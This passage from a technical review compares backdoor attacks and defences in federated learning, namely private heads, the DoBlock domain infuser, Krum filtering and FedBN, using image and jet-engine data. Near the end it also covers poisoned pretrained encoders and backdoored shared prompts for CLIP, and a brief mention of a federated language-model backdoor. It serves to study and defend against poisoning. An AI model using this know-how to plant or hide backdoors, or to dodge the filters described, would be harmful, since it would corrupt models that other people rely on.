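| Poisoned classifier | 100% | 100% |

A clean model would score 10%, because there are ten digits. The backdoor appears to depend entirely on the classifier. The researchers report the same pattern for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

The result is less general than it looks. All four combinations of extractor and classifier labelled 98% or 99% of clean digits correctly. A classifier usually can't use features from a separately trained extractor, so the two models had probably started from the same parameters and stayed similar. If their extractors were nearly the same, exchanging them would change little. LeNet is also small, and the classifier made up two of its four layers.

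The 100% result for a clean extractor with a poisoned classifier also contrasts with the control by Fan and colleagues, where clean models stayed near 10% after adaptation. The images may explain the difference. The trigger in the MNIST attacks was a white square in the top right corner, where a digit image is normally black, so almost any extractor would detect it. An extractor is more likely to miss a small pattern on a colour photograph.

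The main experiments had 100 clients, of which 30 took part in each of 200 rounds. Malicious clients poisoned 30% of their data. With 90% of clients malicious, the average success rates on the honest clients' models were as follows:

| Data and attack | FedAvg | *FL-PLAS* |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, added mark | 100% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, added mark | 35% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100, added mark | 49% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, green cars labelled as birds | 46% | 0.4% |
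| CIFAR-10, edge-case aircraft labelled as trucks | 84% | 47% |

The private classifier worked well in four of the five tests, even though 90% of clients were malicious. However, some of the attacks were weak even without it. One had an ASR of only 35% under FedAvg, while Dao and colleagues measured 58.2% on the same data with only 10% of clients attacking. The low figures for the private classifier would be more convincing if the attacks had reliably succeeded without it.

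The edge-case attack still reached 47%, although every other defence in the comparison did worse, at 85% or more. These aircraft are real objects with their own features, and a clean head has to assign them to some class. Trucks and aircraft may already share enough features for an unattacked model to confuse them in unusual pictures. The malicious majority could also have trained the extractor to represent these aircraft as trucks, which no clean head would correct. Measuring how often an unattacked model classifies the same aircraft as trucks would help separate the two causes.

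### Where does the head begin?

*FL-PLAS* also varied the number of shared layers, using CIFAR-10 and MobileNet, a compact network for phones, again with 90% of clients malicious. The thirteenth layer is the classifier, so sharing 12 layers keeps only the classifier private.

| Layers shared | Main-task accuracy | ASR on honest clients' models | ASR on malicious clients' models |
|---|---|---|---|
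| 10 | 77.0% | 11.0% | 45.5% |
| 11 | 78.1% | 10.9% | 46.3% |
| 12 | 78.5% | 36.9% | 76.9% |

Another row, for 13 layers, appears to be garbled, so it can't be used as evidence that sharing the classifier is safe. It lacks one value and gives an ASR of 0% for both honest and malicious clients. Sharing all 13 layers would amount to FedAvg, which had an ASR of 35% in the main experiment, and the researchers conclude that sharing more layers weakens the defence.

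If the head means the last layer, the other rows don't fit the claim that only the head matters. With only the classifier private, the ASR was 36.9%, about as high as for FedAvg in the main experiment. Keeping one more layer private lowered it to 10.9%. None of these figures matches the 5% from the main experiment for an added mark on the same data and network, so the settings probably differed, and the two tests can only be compared roughly.

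The three-feature example shows how a single layer could make this difference. Suppose layer 11 outputs (1, 0, 5), where the third feature represents the trigger. If layer 12 adds 0.6 times the trigger feature to the class B feature and then drops the trigger feature, its output is (1, 3, 0). A client that shares layer 12 receives this step from the attackers, so its clean classifier predicts B. If the client instead keeps layer 12 private, it trains the layer only on clean images, and nothing in that training encourages the layer to learn the step.

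The swap experiment can be reconciled with this because its classifier included two layers of LeNet. The link between trigger and label may sit in the last few layers together, and the researchers report that the neurons that respond to the backdoor are mostly near the end of the network. The number of layers will depend on the network. The researchers advise choosing the boundary between shared and private layers separately for each design, and advise against sharing the whole extractor by default.

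The backdoor's success rate on the malicious clients' own models also fell, from 76.9% to 46.3%, when clients shared 11 layers instead of 12. The gap between malicious and honest clients narrowed only slightly, from 40 percentage points to 35. Much of the improvement therefore came from the backdoor being weaker on all clients, perhaps because the attackers could no longer combine their work on layer 12. Honest clients benefit just as much whatever the cause, but an attacker who trained its own copy more thoroughly might undo some of that benefit.

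## How does DoBlock keep the whole classifying model on the client and still share knowledge?

The layer test on *FL-PLAS* suggests that a client is safer when it keeps more than the last layer private. DoBlock goes much further, since clients share only the small style module, which Tan and colleagues call the domain infuser. This module changes each image before it reaches the private model. Sharing it is meant to let clients help each other deal with differences in brightness, contrast and texture without exchanging anything about which features belong to which label.

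### Inside the domain infuser

The infuser takes an image $x$ and produces a restyled image $\tilde{x}$ of the same size:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{Conv}_1(x)), \qquad q = Q(h_1), \qquad z = \mathrm{DoE}(q)$$

$$h_2 = \mathrm{Conv}_2(h_1), \qquad \tilde{x} = \gamma_z \odot h_2 + \beta_z$$

1. The first convolution slides small filters across the image to pick out simple patterns such as edges. The ReLU function replaces negative values with 0.
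2. The domain classifier $Q$ estimates which domain the image comes from. Its output $q$ is a list of probabilities, one per domain, so there are four for Digits.
3. The domain embedder, DoE, turns these probabilities into "domain maps" $z$, which have the same dimensions as the image.
4. A second convolution processes the output of the first.
5. The infuser computes a scale $\gamma_z$ and a shift $\beta_z$ from the domain maps and applies them to each channel of the result.

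*FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) introduced this last step, feature-wise linear modulation, for a system that answers questions about pictures. One network processed the question and set a scale and a shift for each feature of another network, which processed the picture. Related methods had already used scaling and shifting to restyle images. DoBlock uses the estimated domain in place of the question.

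Suppose the infuser has learned a scale of 2 and a shift of 0.1 for a dark domain, and a scale of 1 and a shift of 0 for a bright one. If it estimates that a grey-scale image is 90% likely to be from the dark domain and blends the two settings in that proportion, the scale is 1.9 and the shift is 0.09. If the convolutions leave the pixels unchanged, pixel values of 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.47 and 0.85. The image is brighter, and the difference between the two values has nearly doubled.

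### How a client trains and predicts

Each client $m$ has a private model with parameters $w_m$. A round has four steps:

1. The server sends every client the current global infuser.
2. The client freezes its private model and trains the infuser on its own images.
3. The client freezes the infuser and trains its private model on original images and sometimes on restyled ones as well.
4. The client uploads the infuser only. The server averages the infusers, giving more weight to clients with more data.

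In step 2, the client minimises

$$L_{\text{adapt}} = \mathrm{CE}(f(\tilde{x}; w_m), y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, k_m)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the private model $f$ gives the label $y$ a low probability. It rewards any restyling that helps the private model classify the image. The second term measures how far the estimated domain $q$ is from the client's actual domain $k_m$, and $\alpha$ was 1 in the experiments. (If $k_m$ is 1 for the right domain and 0 for the others, this term as written is infinite whenever $q$ is not completely certain, so the code presumably uses a reversed or smoothed version.)

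The second term requires each client to know its domain and all clients to agree on a list of domains. It also depends on averaging, because all of a client's images come from one domain and the client could minimise the term by predicting that domain for every image. The domain classifier can learn to tell domains apart only when the server combines infusers from different domains.

In step 3, the client minimises

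$$L_{\text{mix}} = B \cdot \mathrm{CE}(f(\tilde{x}; w_m), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f(x; w_m), y)$$

where $B$ is 1 with probability $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, the value in the experiments, original images count twice as much on average as restyled ones. Tan and colleagues include the original images because the infuser may not have adapted the features completely.

To make a prediction, the client passes an image through the global infuser and then through its private model. The private model trained on images from the client's own version of the infuser, before the server averaged it with the others, so the images it receives at prediction time do not exactly match those it trained on.

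In DoBlock, the weight $\theta$ from the earlier examples, which links a trigger to the target label, is part of the private model, so an honest client's copy stays at 0, as in FedRep. Unlike in FedRep, the client also trains all of its classifying model's feature layers itself, so an attacker can't use them to move a triggered image towards the target class. The attacker can influence an honest client only through the infuser.

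### Results on Digits and PACS

The main experiments had 20 clients, five for each of the four domains, and two of each five were malicious. The clients' class mixes were also uneven. Every client took part in all 200 rounds, and the attack ran for the last 100. Malicious clients poisoned half of their data with a fixed pixel pattern and the target label. The private model was a small four-layer network for Digits and ResNet-18 for PACS. The results are averages over the last five rounds, measured on honest clients:

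| Domain | FedAvg: accuracy | DoBlock: accuracy | DoBlock: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: MNIST (handwriting) | 97.81% | 98.24% | 0.11% |
| Digits: USPS (handwriting) | 96.48% | 97.66% | 0.07% |
| Digits: SYN (computer-generated) | 44.58% | 72.25% | 1.91% |
| Digits: SVHN (house numbers) | 89.07% | 92.59% | 0.77% |
| **Digits: average** | 81.99% | 90.19% | 0.72% |
| PACS: paintings | 75.75% | 90.22% | 6.42% |
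| PACS: cartoons | 87.70% | 94.07% | 1.62% |
| PACS: photos | 90.64% | 96.46% | 0.56% |
| PACS: sketches | 88.94% | 88.24% | 0.25% |
| **PACS: average** | 85.76% | 92.25% | 2.22% |

Under FedAvg, the attack success rate was 99.39% on Digits and 100% on PACS, as in the earlier test of triggers and labels. DoBlock reduced it to about the rate for the unattacked models in that test.

Accuracy also rose, but unevenly. On Digits, it rose by nearly 28 points for the computer-generated digits and by less than 4 in each of the other domains. On sketches, DoBlock was slightly less accurate than FedAvg.

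Tan and colleagues state in the abstract that DoBlock keeps attack success rates below 2.5%. The averages are below that figure, but the rate for paintings was 6.42%. The private models may confuse some paintings with the target class, or the trigger may have some effect in this domain. Accuracy was 0.7 points lower on triggered paintings than on clean ones, but slightly higher on triggered images in the other three PACS domains. These differences are small and come from a single random seed, so they could be due to chance. Measuring DoBlock's attack success rate on paintings without any attackers would help distinguish between the two explanations.

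### Why the filters did worse

Tan and colleagues also tested 12 existing defences, most of which try to find or limit malicious updates. These are some of the results under the same attack:

| Defence | Digits: accuracy | Digits: ASR | PACS: accuracy | PACS: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 77.43% | 98.59% | 80.78% | 100.00% |
| FLAME | 76.15% | 95.87% | 78.44% | 100.00% |
| FoolsGold | 60.71% | 80.61% | 78.50% | 48.24% |
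| MMA | 79.19% | 33.42% | 88.60% | 99.49% |
| MASA | 62.20% | 34.94% | 77.62% | 12.02% |
| Lockdown | 53.61% | 32.10% | 38.96% | 54.02% |
| DoBlock | 90.19% | 0.72% | 92.25% | 2.22% |

MMA, which combines several measures of distance between updates, had one of the lowest attack success rates among the existing defences on Digits but failed almost completely on PACS.

Some filters let the malicious updates through, and the results for single domains suggest that they also removed honest clients. With FLAME, accuracy on PACS was 99.74% for photos but 41.73% for sketches, compared with 90.64% and 88.94% under FedAvg. Multi-Krum had a similar gap. Sketches have little colour or texture, so honest updates from sketch clients probably looked like outliers. Discarding them would explain why the model became better at photos and much worse at sketches.

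Detection can fail when clients have different mixes of data. In *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026), drones trained a shared model to recognise fake GPS signals, and the server tested how each drone's model responded to a set of probe inputs. The server divided each suspicious difference by the typical spread among clients. When all clients had the same mix of genuine and fake signals, it flagged every malicious client in every round. It flagged 8% when the mix differed mildly between clients, and none when it differed moderately.

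The drop happens because the score is divided by the spread. Suppose a malicious model scores 0.10 below the median. That stands out if clients typically differ from the median by 0.02, since it is five times the usual difference, but it looks normal if they typically differ by 0.10. This experiment varied the mix of classes and not their appearance, but any cause of disagreement among honest clients should have the same effect. The system still had some protection under skew, mostly from taking the median of the clients' updates, which doesn't require the server to identify attackers.

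FoolsGold uses the opposite signal, giving less weight to clients whose updates are very similar, on the assumption that they are colluding. *FedSurrogate* (2026) points out that honest updates can also resemble each other when data are uneven. Under domain skew, honest clients from the same domain could produce such similar updates. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) tries to keep filtering workable by adding a term to the clients' loss that makes honest updates more consistent.

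*Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) had the lowest average ASR of the existing defences on Digits. It lets each client train only a subset of the shared model's parameters. In each round, the client drops the smallest parameters from its subset and adds others that matter more for its own data. At the end, the server zeroes every parameter that too few clients have kept, on the assumption that honest clients don't need parameters that detect a trigger. In the researchers' own tests on uneven data, this cut the ASR by 83% and accuracy by only 2.7%.

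That reasoning may fail under domain skew, because clients from different domains may need different parameters and a vote could remove some that are essential to one domain. Accuracy with Lockdown fell to 22.86% on the computer-generated digits. The high share of attackers also matters, because if a parameter needs the support of half the clients, 8 attackers out of 20 can keep it with the support of only two honest clients. The 32.10% average is somewhat doubtful. For house numbers, the published shares of triggered images given the target label and the correct label add up to 105%, which is impossible if both refer to the same images.

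We can learn little about filtering from some of the other failures. FLTrust, which compares updates with one that the server trains on its own clean data, ended with 11.85% accuracy and a 100% ASR on Digits. A model that gave every image the target label would score about the same, so training had probably collapsed. Tan and colleagues ran each defence with its recommended settings, and some might have done better with settings chosen for domain skew. The comparison is strong evidence that DoBlock resists this attack better than these defences do at their recommended settings, but weaker evidence that no filter can work.

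### Other attacks and the parts of the infuser

In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on only a piece of the trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. DoBlock kept the attack success rate (ASR) at 0.81% on Digits and 2.32% on PACS. Among existing defences, MMA had the lowest ASR on Digits, at 1.43%, but its accuracy was 79.11%, compared with 90.92% for DoBlock. On PACS, FLAME had an ASR of 7.00%, although it had failed completely against the fixed pattern.

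Tan and colleagues tried six more attacks on DoBlock, including the SIG wave pattern, enlarged updates, Neurotoxin and clean-label poisoning. Average success rates were between 0.54% and 0.87% on Digits and between 1.60% and 2.45% on PACS. The main tables don't include their success rates under FedAvg, so it is unclear how strong these attacks were in this setting. Several were also designed to get a backdoor into a fully shared model, which DoBlock doesn't have.

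The most extreme test left only one honest client in each domain. The ASR was 0.87% on Digits and 2.03% on PACS, so DoBlock does not seem to need an honest majority against ordinary attacks. The honest clients' accuracy was slightly higher than in the main experiment, at 91.23% and 92.45%. This could mean that malicious clients still contributed useful infusers, since they trained partly on clean data. It could also mean that the honest clients got most of their accuracy from their private models and gained little from sharing.

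The researchers then removed parts of the infuser, with these results for the fixed pattern:

| Version of DoBlock | Digits: accuracy | Digits: ASR | PACS: accuracy | PACS: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No FiLM and no domain classifier | 87.37% | 1.50% | 90.54% | 2.38% |
| No domain classifier | 88.81% | 1.11% | 91.15% | 2.42% |
| Complete | 90.19% | 0.72% | 92.25% | 2.22% |

The two parts together added 2.8 points of accuracy on Digits and 1.7 on PACS, but had little effect on the backdoor. Against the distributed attack on PACS, the complete version had the highest ASR of the three, at 2.32%, compared with 1.85% and 1.96% for the others. Tan and colleagues attribute the protection to the overall architecture, which fits these results. In all three versions, clients shared some form of infuser, so the table can't show how much accuracy they gain from sharing one.

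### The missing comparisons

Without the infuser, DoBlock would amount to local-only training, which is also missing from the main comparisons. The accuracy of local-only models would show how much clients gain from the infuser, and their ASR would show how often private models assign the target label to triggered images when no attacker can influence them. If their ASR on paintings were also about 6%, the infuser would probably not be the cause.

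Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning with Domain Shift Eraser*, provide some of the missing accuracy figures, although their setting was different. They used AlexNet, an older image network, gave each domain to a single client and had no attackers. These are accuracies over all test images, averaged over five runs:

| Method | PACS | Office-Caltech10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
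| Local-only training | 61.29% | 64.47% | 57.10% |
| FedAvg | 74.30% | 82.60% | 69.17% |
| FedBN | 81.58% | 83.08% | 74.75% |
| Ditto | 82.02% | 84.12% | 75.18% |

Local-only training was 12 to 18 points worse than FedAvg. If that also held in the DoBlock experiments, the infuser would have to raise accuracy well above that of local-only training, since DoBlock beat FedAvg on both datasets. However, FedBN and Ditto beat FedAvg by more than 7 points on PACS, while DoBlock under attack was about 6 points more accurate than FedAvg without an attack. DoBlock may therefore be no more accurate than ordinary personalised methods, which would also benefit from letting each client's model specialise in its own domain. Most of the methods that Tan and colleagues compared with DoBlock train one model for all domains.

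FedRep is missing too, so the results do not show whether keeping the whole model private blocks more than keeping only the head. The earlier CIFAR-10 results for FedRep don't answer this, because those clients differed mainly in their classes, and the attacks and the share of attackers also differed. If FedRep did nearly as well under domain skew, many clients might prefer it because it lets them train a whole feature extractor together.

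### Could the infuser carry a backdoor?

Tan and colleagues describe the infuser as "incapable of embedding malicious associations". They argue that it is too simple to learn a link between trigger and label, that it handles style, not classes, and that only the private models learn which features go with which label.

The formulas do not support a claim that strong. The first term of $L_{\text{adapt}}$ contains the label $y$, which on a malicious client can be the target label. In that case, the term trains the infuser to restyle triggered images so that the private model gives them the target label. Honest clients later pass all their images through the averaged infuser. If it made triggered images look like the target class, a clean private model would misclassify them, much as a clean head did in the earlier example when the shared extractor turned (1, 0, 0) into (1, 3, 0). This is an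 inference from the design, not a demonstrated attack.

Honest clients might or might not undo such a change. As with $\theta$ in the first example, an infuser weight that clean images never use would keep growing, while one that they do use would level off, at 0.22 with 10% of clients malicious and at about 1.3 with 40%. The convolutions apply the same few filters at every position, so clean images use nearly all of their weights, and those weights would probably level off. This is a good reason to expect the infuser to resist backdoors better than a large network would, but it doesn't make a backdoor impossible.

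A convolution also changes only the area around the pixels it responds to, so a small trigger in the corner could not alter the rest of the image this way. But if the trigger changed the domain classifier's estimate, it would change the scale and shift for the whole image. How much harm this could do depends on whether the scale and shift can vary from pixel to pixel, which the formulas leave unclear. The domain maps have a value for every pixel, but Tan and colleagues describe the scaling as channel-wise. With one scale and one shift per channel, as in the original FiLM, this step can change brightness, contrast or colour but can't add a shape. If the shift can vary by pixel, it could add a pattern to the entire image.

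Scaling and shifting can convey more than style. Perez and colleagues built a system that answered 97.7% of questions correctly on a standard test, even though the question could affect how the picture was processed only through FiLM. But that system adjusted 128 features at each of several layers, whereas the infuser adjusts only as many channels as the image has.

*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest measured parallel. A visual prompt is a set of learned pixels, usually a border, that a user adds to every image before giving it to a fixed classifier. The researchers left the classifier clean and trained only the prompt on poisoned data. In most tests, more than 99% of triggered images got the target label, compared with 9% to 21% for clean prompts, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. In one series of tests, the attack success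 rate fell from 84% to 18% as the gap between the trigger and the border grew from 26 to 54 pixels, though optimising the trigger pattern restored much of the effect for triggers in the centre.

The infuser is more flexible than the prompt in one respect, because its output depends on the image while the prompt is the same for every image. However, the attackers trained the prompt on the same classifier that the victim used, and nobody averaged it with honest prompts. They would have neither advantage against DoBlock. A DoBlock attacker does not have the honest clients' private models and would need an infuser that fools several different ones. Averaging alone does not rule out such an attack, since Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) found in *SABRE-FL* that averaged prompts for a model that matches images with text can carry a backdoor.

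The low success rates in the DoBlock experiments are weaker evidence on this point than they seem. Tan and colleagues assume that malicious clients follow the training protocol, in which case a malicious client's private model can learn the trigger by itself and leave the infuser little to learn. How much a triggered image changes the infuser depends on the private model's prediction error. The error is 0.01 if that model already gives the target label a probability of 99%, but about a hundred times as large, 0.99, if the model is clean and gives the label 1%. In these experiments the private models were clean when the attack began, so triggered images may have changed the infuser strongly at first. But the honest clients then had about 100 rounds to undo those changes before the final measurements.

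Enlarging the malicious updates would not help an attacker much if the uploaded infuser contained little of the backdoor. Testing the claim directly would require an attacker that targets the infuser itself. Tan and colleagues include no such attacker in their main experiments or in the topics they list for their appendices. The evaluation of Lockdown did include attackers who knew about the defence, and Huang, Hu and colleagues report that one who knew which parameters would survive the final vote could get past it.

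Honest clients could also measure how much of a backdoor the infuser carries by comparing ASR with and without it. Their private models can make predictions without the infuser because they train on original images as well as restyled ones. Comparing accuracy in the same way would show how much a client would lose by leaving the infuser out.

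## Can the shared part carry a backdoor to clients whose private part is clean?

As the three-feature example showed, a clean private head still misclassifies triggered inputs if the shared extractor gives them features like those of the target class. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* reports what seems to be such a failure in a model that predicts jet-engine faults.

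### A backdoor that hides engine faults

The data come from a NASA simulation in which engines run until they fail. For each example, the model receives readings from 17 sensors over 30 cycles. One head estimates how many cycles the engine has left, and the other predicts whether it will fail within the next 30.

Four clients hold 50 engines each. Two have engines in which only the compressor wears out, while the other two also have engines with fan faults. A single pair of heads fits these two groups badly, so the researchers used FedRep, keeping both heads private and sharing the rest of the model. The private heads contain only 130 of the model's 30,018 parameters.

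One of the two clients with fan faults was malicious. In 30% of its examples, it replaced one temperature reading with an unusually low value and labelled the engine healthy. The ASR here is the share of engines close to failure that the model classifies as healthy when the trigger is present.

Under FedAvg the ASR was 94.9%. Under FedRep it averaged 63.3% on the honest clients' models and 61.6% on the attacker's own. A clean head therefore gave no more protection than a head that had trained on the trigger. These are the five runs behind the FedRep averages, each with a different random seed:

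| Round the model came from | ASR on the attacker's model | ASR on honest clients' models |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 18.2% | 14.1% |
| 21 | 48.1% | 59.9% |
| 35 | 61.7% | 61.2% |
| 45 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 47 | 80.0% | 81.4% |

The honest clients' ASR ranged from 14% to 100% across runs, so the average is a poor guide to any single run. Within each run, though, the honest clients and the attacker were never more than 12 points apart. A statistical test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.875), but the researchers warn that this doesn't prove the rates are equal. The test could hardly have found a significant difference, because it ignores the run with no difference, and with four runs left its p-value can't fall below 0.125, however large the differences. The close match within each run is better evidence that the rates are similar.

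The researchers attribute this to the poison acting on the shared representation, which every head has to use. Suppose the extractor reduces each example to a single wear level, and each head predicts a fault when the level is above its own threshold, 2 for one client and 3 for another. A badly worn engine has a level of 4, so both heads predict a fault. If the attacker trains the extractor to output 1 whenever the trigger is present, both heads classify the engine as healthy. Neither head has learned anything about the trigger, and neither can detect the fault, because the extractor has removed the evidence of wear.

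FedRep's average ASR was still 32 points lower than FedAvg's. The researchers attribute the gap to timing. They kept the model from the round with the best test score in each run, and the two runs where that round came earliest had the lowest ASRs, probably because the backdoor had had less time to build up. An operator couldn't rely on such timing for protection. Five runs are too few to confirm the explanation, and comparing FedAvg and FedRep at the same round would test it more directly.

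### Why private heads protected less than in the image tests

Fan and colleagues measured an ASR of only 13% to 28% for FedRep on photographs divided unevenly among clients. Several differences could explain the higher rates on engines, but no experiment has isolated their effects.

The fault head has only two possible outputs, so every triggered fault it misses counts as a success for the attacker. With ten classes, many errors would produce a label other than the attacker's target. The clients' heads are probably also more alike. Every client has both worn and healthy engines, and wear presumably looks similar across clients, so an extractor that makes one head miss wear will make the others miss it too. When photographs were divided evenly among clients, which should also make the heads similar, FedRep's ASR was about 95%.

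The attacker also had more influence because it supplied a quarter of every average. In the earlier calculation for a weight that honest training halves each round, raising the attacker's share from a tenth to a quarter triples the level at which the unwanted part settles. When the researchers repeated the engine test with six clients, reducing the attacker's share to a sixth, the ASR under FedAvg fell from 94.9% to 45.8%.

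*FL-PLAS* found that keeping one more layer private helped considerably. In the engine model, an obvious candidate is the 4,160-parameter layer just before the heads, but the clients shared that layer in this experiment.

The idea that similar heads weaken the protection is older than the engine study. *BapFL* (2024) responded to Qin and colleagues, who had found that private heads resist backdoors. It attributes this resistance to differences between the malicious clients' heads and the honest ones, which come from uneven data and grow when the attacker poisons its own data. *BapFL* presents an attack designed for private-head methods that reduces the effect of these differences. The attack worked on three image datasets and remained a serious threat under all six defences tested.

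### Filtering the shared extractor

A private head can't repair a poisoned extractor, but the server can try to prevent the poisoning. The engine researchers tried this with Krum, a filter that keeps one client's update in each round and discards the rest. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total. With $n$ clients and $f$ assumed attackers, it counts the nearest $n - f - 2$ neighbours, which is just one for four clients and one attacker.

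Suppose each update is a single number. The honest clients send 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, and the attacker sends 3.0. The closest pair is 1.0 and 1.2, so these two tie for the smallest total distance and Krum keeps one of them. If the attacker sends 1.25 instead, the closest pair is 1.2 and 1.25, and Krum may keep the malicious update. Krum works only while the malicious update is farther from the honest ones than they are from each other.

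In the combined defence, the server applied Krum to the extractors and the heads stayed private. The researchers also tested it with six clients and on harder data, in which the engines operate under six different flight conditions:

| Setting | FedAvg: ASR | Krum alone: ASR | FedRep with Krum: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clients | 94.9% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| Six clients | 45.8% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Four clients, harder data | 99.9% | 16.1% | 14.7% |

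Most of the protection seems to come from Krum. With four clients, adding private heads to Krum lowered the ASR from 6.4% to 2.8%, but the standard deviation for Krum alone was 10 points. With six clients, the combination did slightly worse than Krum alone.

In the four-client test, the attacker's own model had an ASR of only 2.7%, even though its head had trained on triggered examples. Its extractor came from an honest client and apparently gave the head too little trigger signal to learn from.

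Timing could also account for some of the improvement here, because the models with Krum came from rounds 14 to 22, but it is unlikely to account for most of it. Without Krum, one FedRep run had already reached an ASR of 59.9% by round 21, while the latest model with Krum, from round 22, had an ASR of 3.8%.

The filter makes predictions less accurate because the server discards three of the four extractors in every round. Under the same attack, the root-mean-square error in predicted engine life rose from 15.8 cycles with FedRep alone to 17.6 with the filter added. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires at least five clients when one is malicious, so only the six-client test meets that condition.

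Filtering helped much less in the image experiments. Fan and colleagues combined FedRep with Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that lie close together instead of keeping one. The ASR fell by 6 points for one of the six established attacks and by less than 2 for the others, while accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points. Filtering could lower the ASR only slightly because most of the rates were already near the 10% expected without a backdoor.

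FedBN left more of the backdoor for the filter to remove. Adding Multi-Krum lowered the ASR for five attacks but raised it from 54.8% to 73.5% for the sixth, which keeps each malicious update close to the global model, much like sending 1.25 instead of 3.0 in the example. The engine researchers used a fixed trigger and an attacker that didn't try to imitate honest updates, and they don't claim that their defence would stop one that did.

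### Conflicting results for FedBN

The published results for FedBN disagree widely even without a filter. The rates from Fan and colleagues were already higher than those from Qin and colleagues, and Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026), in *DCInject*, report 94.9% for a plain patch added to the image. All three groups divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with the same degree of label skew, and ten clients took part in each round. Other settings differed:

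| | Qin and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Birhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR under FedBN | Below 20% | 28–59% | 94.9% |
| Attacks | Patch, faint overlay, wave pattern, unusual images | Six established federated attacks | Patch |
| Malicious clients | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacker controls | Its data | Its data and training | Its data and training |
| Poisoning | Half of the attacker's images, in three of the four attacks | Triggered images make up 20% of the training objective | Share of images unclear |
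| Rounds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-10 | ResNet-10 |

The number of attackers may explain much of the gap between the first two results. Qin and colleagues used a single malicious client, which sent about 100 updates in total, while Fan and colleagues used ten, which together sent about 1,000. When Fan and colleagues used only one malicious client, which the server would pick about once in ten rounds, the two established attacks they tested had low success rates.

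Adding a few attackers can greatly increase the attack success rate (ASR). In *FedGraph* (2026), clients fine-tuned a language model together under FedAvg. The ASR was 13% with one compromised client, 15% with two and 73% with three. A low ASR with one attacker is therefore weak evidence that it will stay low with several.

The gap between the other two results is harder to explain. Birhan and colleagues used the same type of network as Fan and colleagues, the same number of attackers and the same amount of local training per round. Their attackers sent fewer malicious updates, about 400 in total, yet the ASR was much higher. The type of attack may matter, because the plain patch attack was not among the six that Fan and colleagues tested. Poisoning a larger share of the images could also have made the backdoor stronger, but Birhan and colleagues do not report that share, and their "10% poisoning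 ratio" refers only to the share of clients that are malicious.

Both groups also tested Fan and colleagues' attack. Its ASR under FedBN was 82.2% in the original experiments and 91.6% in the later ones. This 9.4-point difference is much smaller than the one for the older attacks, but an ASR of 82.2% could have risen by at most 17.8 points.

A plain patch can get through private normalisation layers under some conditions, and Birhan and colleagues found ASRs above 92% on three other image datasets. Their result doesn't refute the lower figures or show which condition matters. They also give no ASR for the same patch under FedAvg, so we can't tell whether FedBN reduced it slightly or not at all. The result doesn't apply to FedRep either. Settling the question would require running the same attack under FedAvg, FedBN and FedRep while changing one setting at a time.

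### Poisoned pretrained encoders

Clients often start from a feature extractor, or encoder, that someone else has trained on a large dataset. An attacker can plant a backdoor in that encoder, or in the data used to train it, without joining the federated training. Khan and colleagues mention two earlier attacks of this kind, BadEncoder (Jia and colleagues, 2022) and one by Carlini and Terzis (2021).

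A client that downloads a poisoned encoder, freezes it and trains a new head on clean data is much like a FedRep client with a poisoned extractor. In the reset test by Qin and colleagues, new heads on poisoned ResNet-18 extractors still had an ASR of 39% to 47%.

Krum can't protect against an encoder that was poisoned in advance. Every client, honest or not, starts from the same poisoned parameters, so there is no unusual update to discard. The backdoor may weaken if clients train the encoder further on their clean data, but it will stay intact if they freeze the encoder.

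### Backdoors in small shared modules

Large pretrained models have made it common for clients to freeze most of the network and share only a small module. Experiments with shared prompts suggest that whether the module can carry a backdoor depends more on what it does than on how many parameters it has.

These experiments use CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable lists of features. It labels an image by finding the class description with the most similar features. Clients can improve the descriptions by training a prompt, a short series of learned values that the model reads together with each class name. If $f$ is the frozen image encoder, $g$ the frozen text encoder and $P$ the prompt, the predicted label for an image $x$ is

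$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c\, \cos\big(f(x),\, g(P, c)\big)$$

where $c$ runs over the classes and the cosine measures similarity. The prompt therefore does the job of a classifier head, because it helps determine which image features go with which label. Clients that average their prompts share this mapping, however few parameters the prompt has.

An attacker can influence the prediction through a trigger that changes the image features and through a poisoned prompt. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its true class and 0.20 to the target class. The trigger alone might raise its similarity to the target class to 0.28, which is still below 0.30. If the poisoned prompt adds another 0.04, the triggered image reaches 0.32 and gets the target label. Without the trigger, the same image reaches only 0.24 and keeps its correct label, so main-task accuracy hardly changes.

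Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowFPT*, tested both parts. They had 20 clients, one of them malicious, and tried three image datasets, three types of prompt and nine ways of combining the updates. The strongest of the older attacks in each setting had an average ASR of 20% to 55%. The researchers' own attack, whose trigger exploits the frozen image encoder, reached 90% to nearly 100%. These are the results for one dataset, Caltech101, with prompts on the text side:

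| Version of the attack | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Random trigger | 21.3% |
| Trigger designed for the encoder, no poisoned prompt | 49.8% |
| Trigger designed for the encoder, with poisoned prompt | 90.4% |

With the designed trigger, about half of the triggered images were classified as the target label, even though the attacker hadn't poisoned anything it shared. All clients use the same frozen encoder, so a trigger the attacker designs on its own copy also affects the other clients' copies. This isn't a backdoor in the strict sense, because the model hasn't learned anything from the attacker. Keeping parameters out of the average can't stop this attack, because the attack doesn't depend on averaging.

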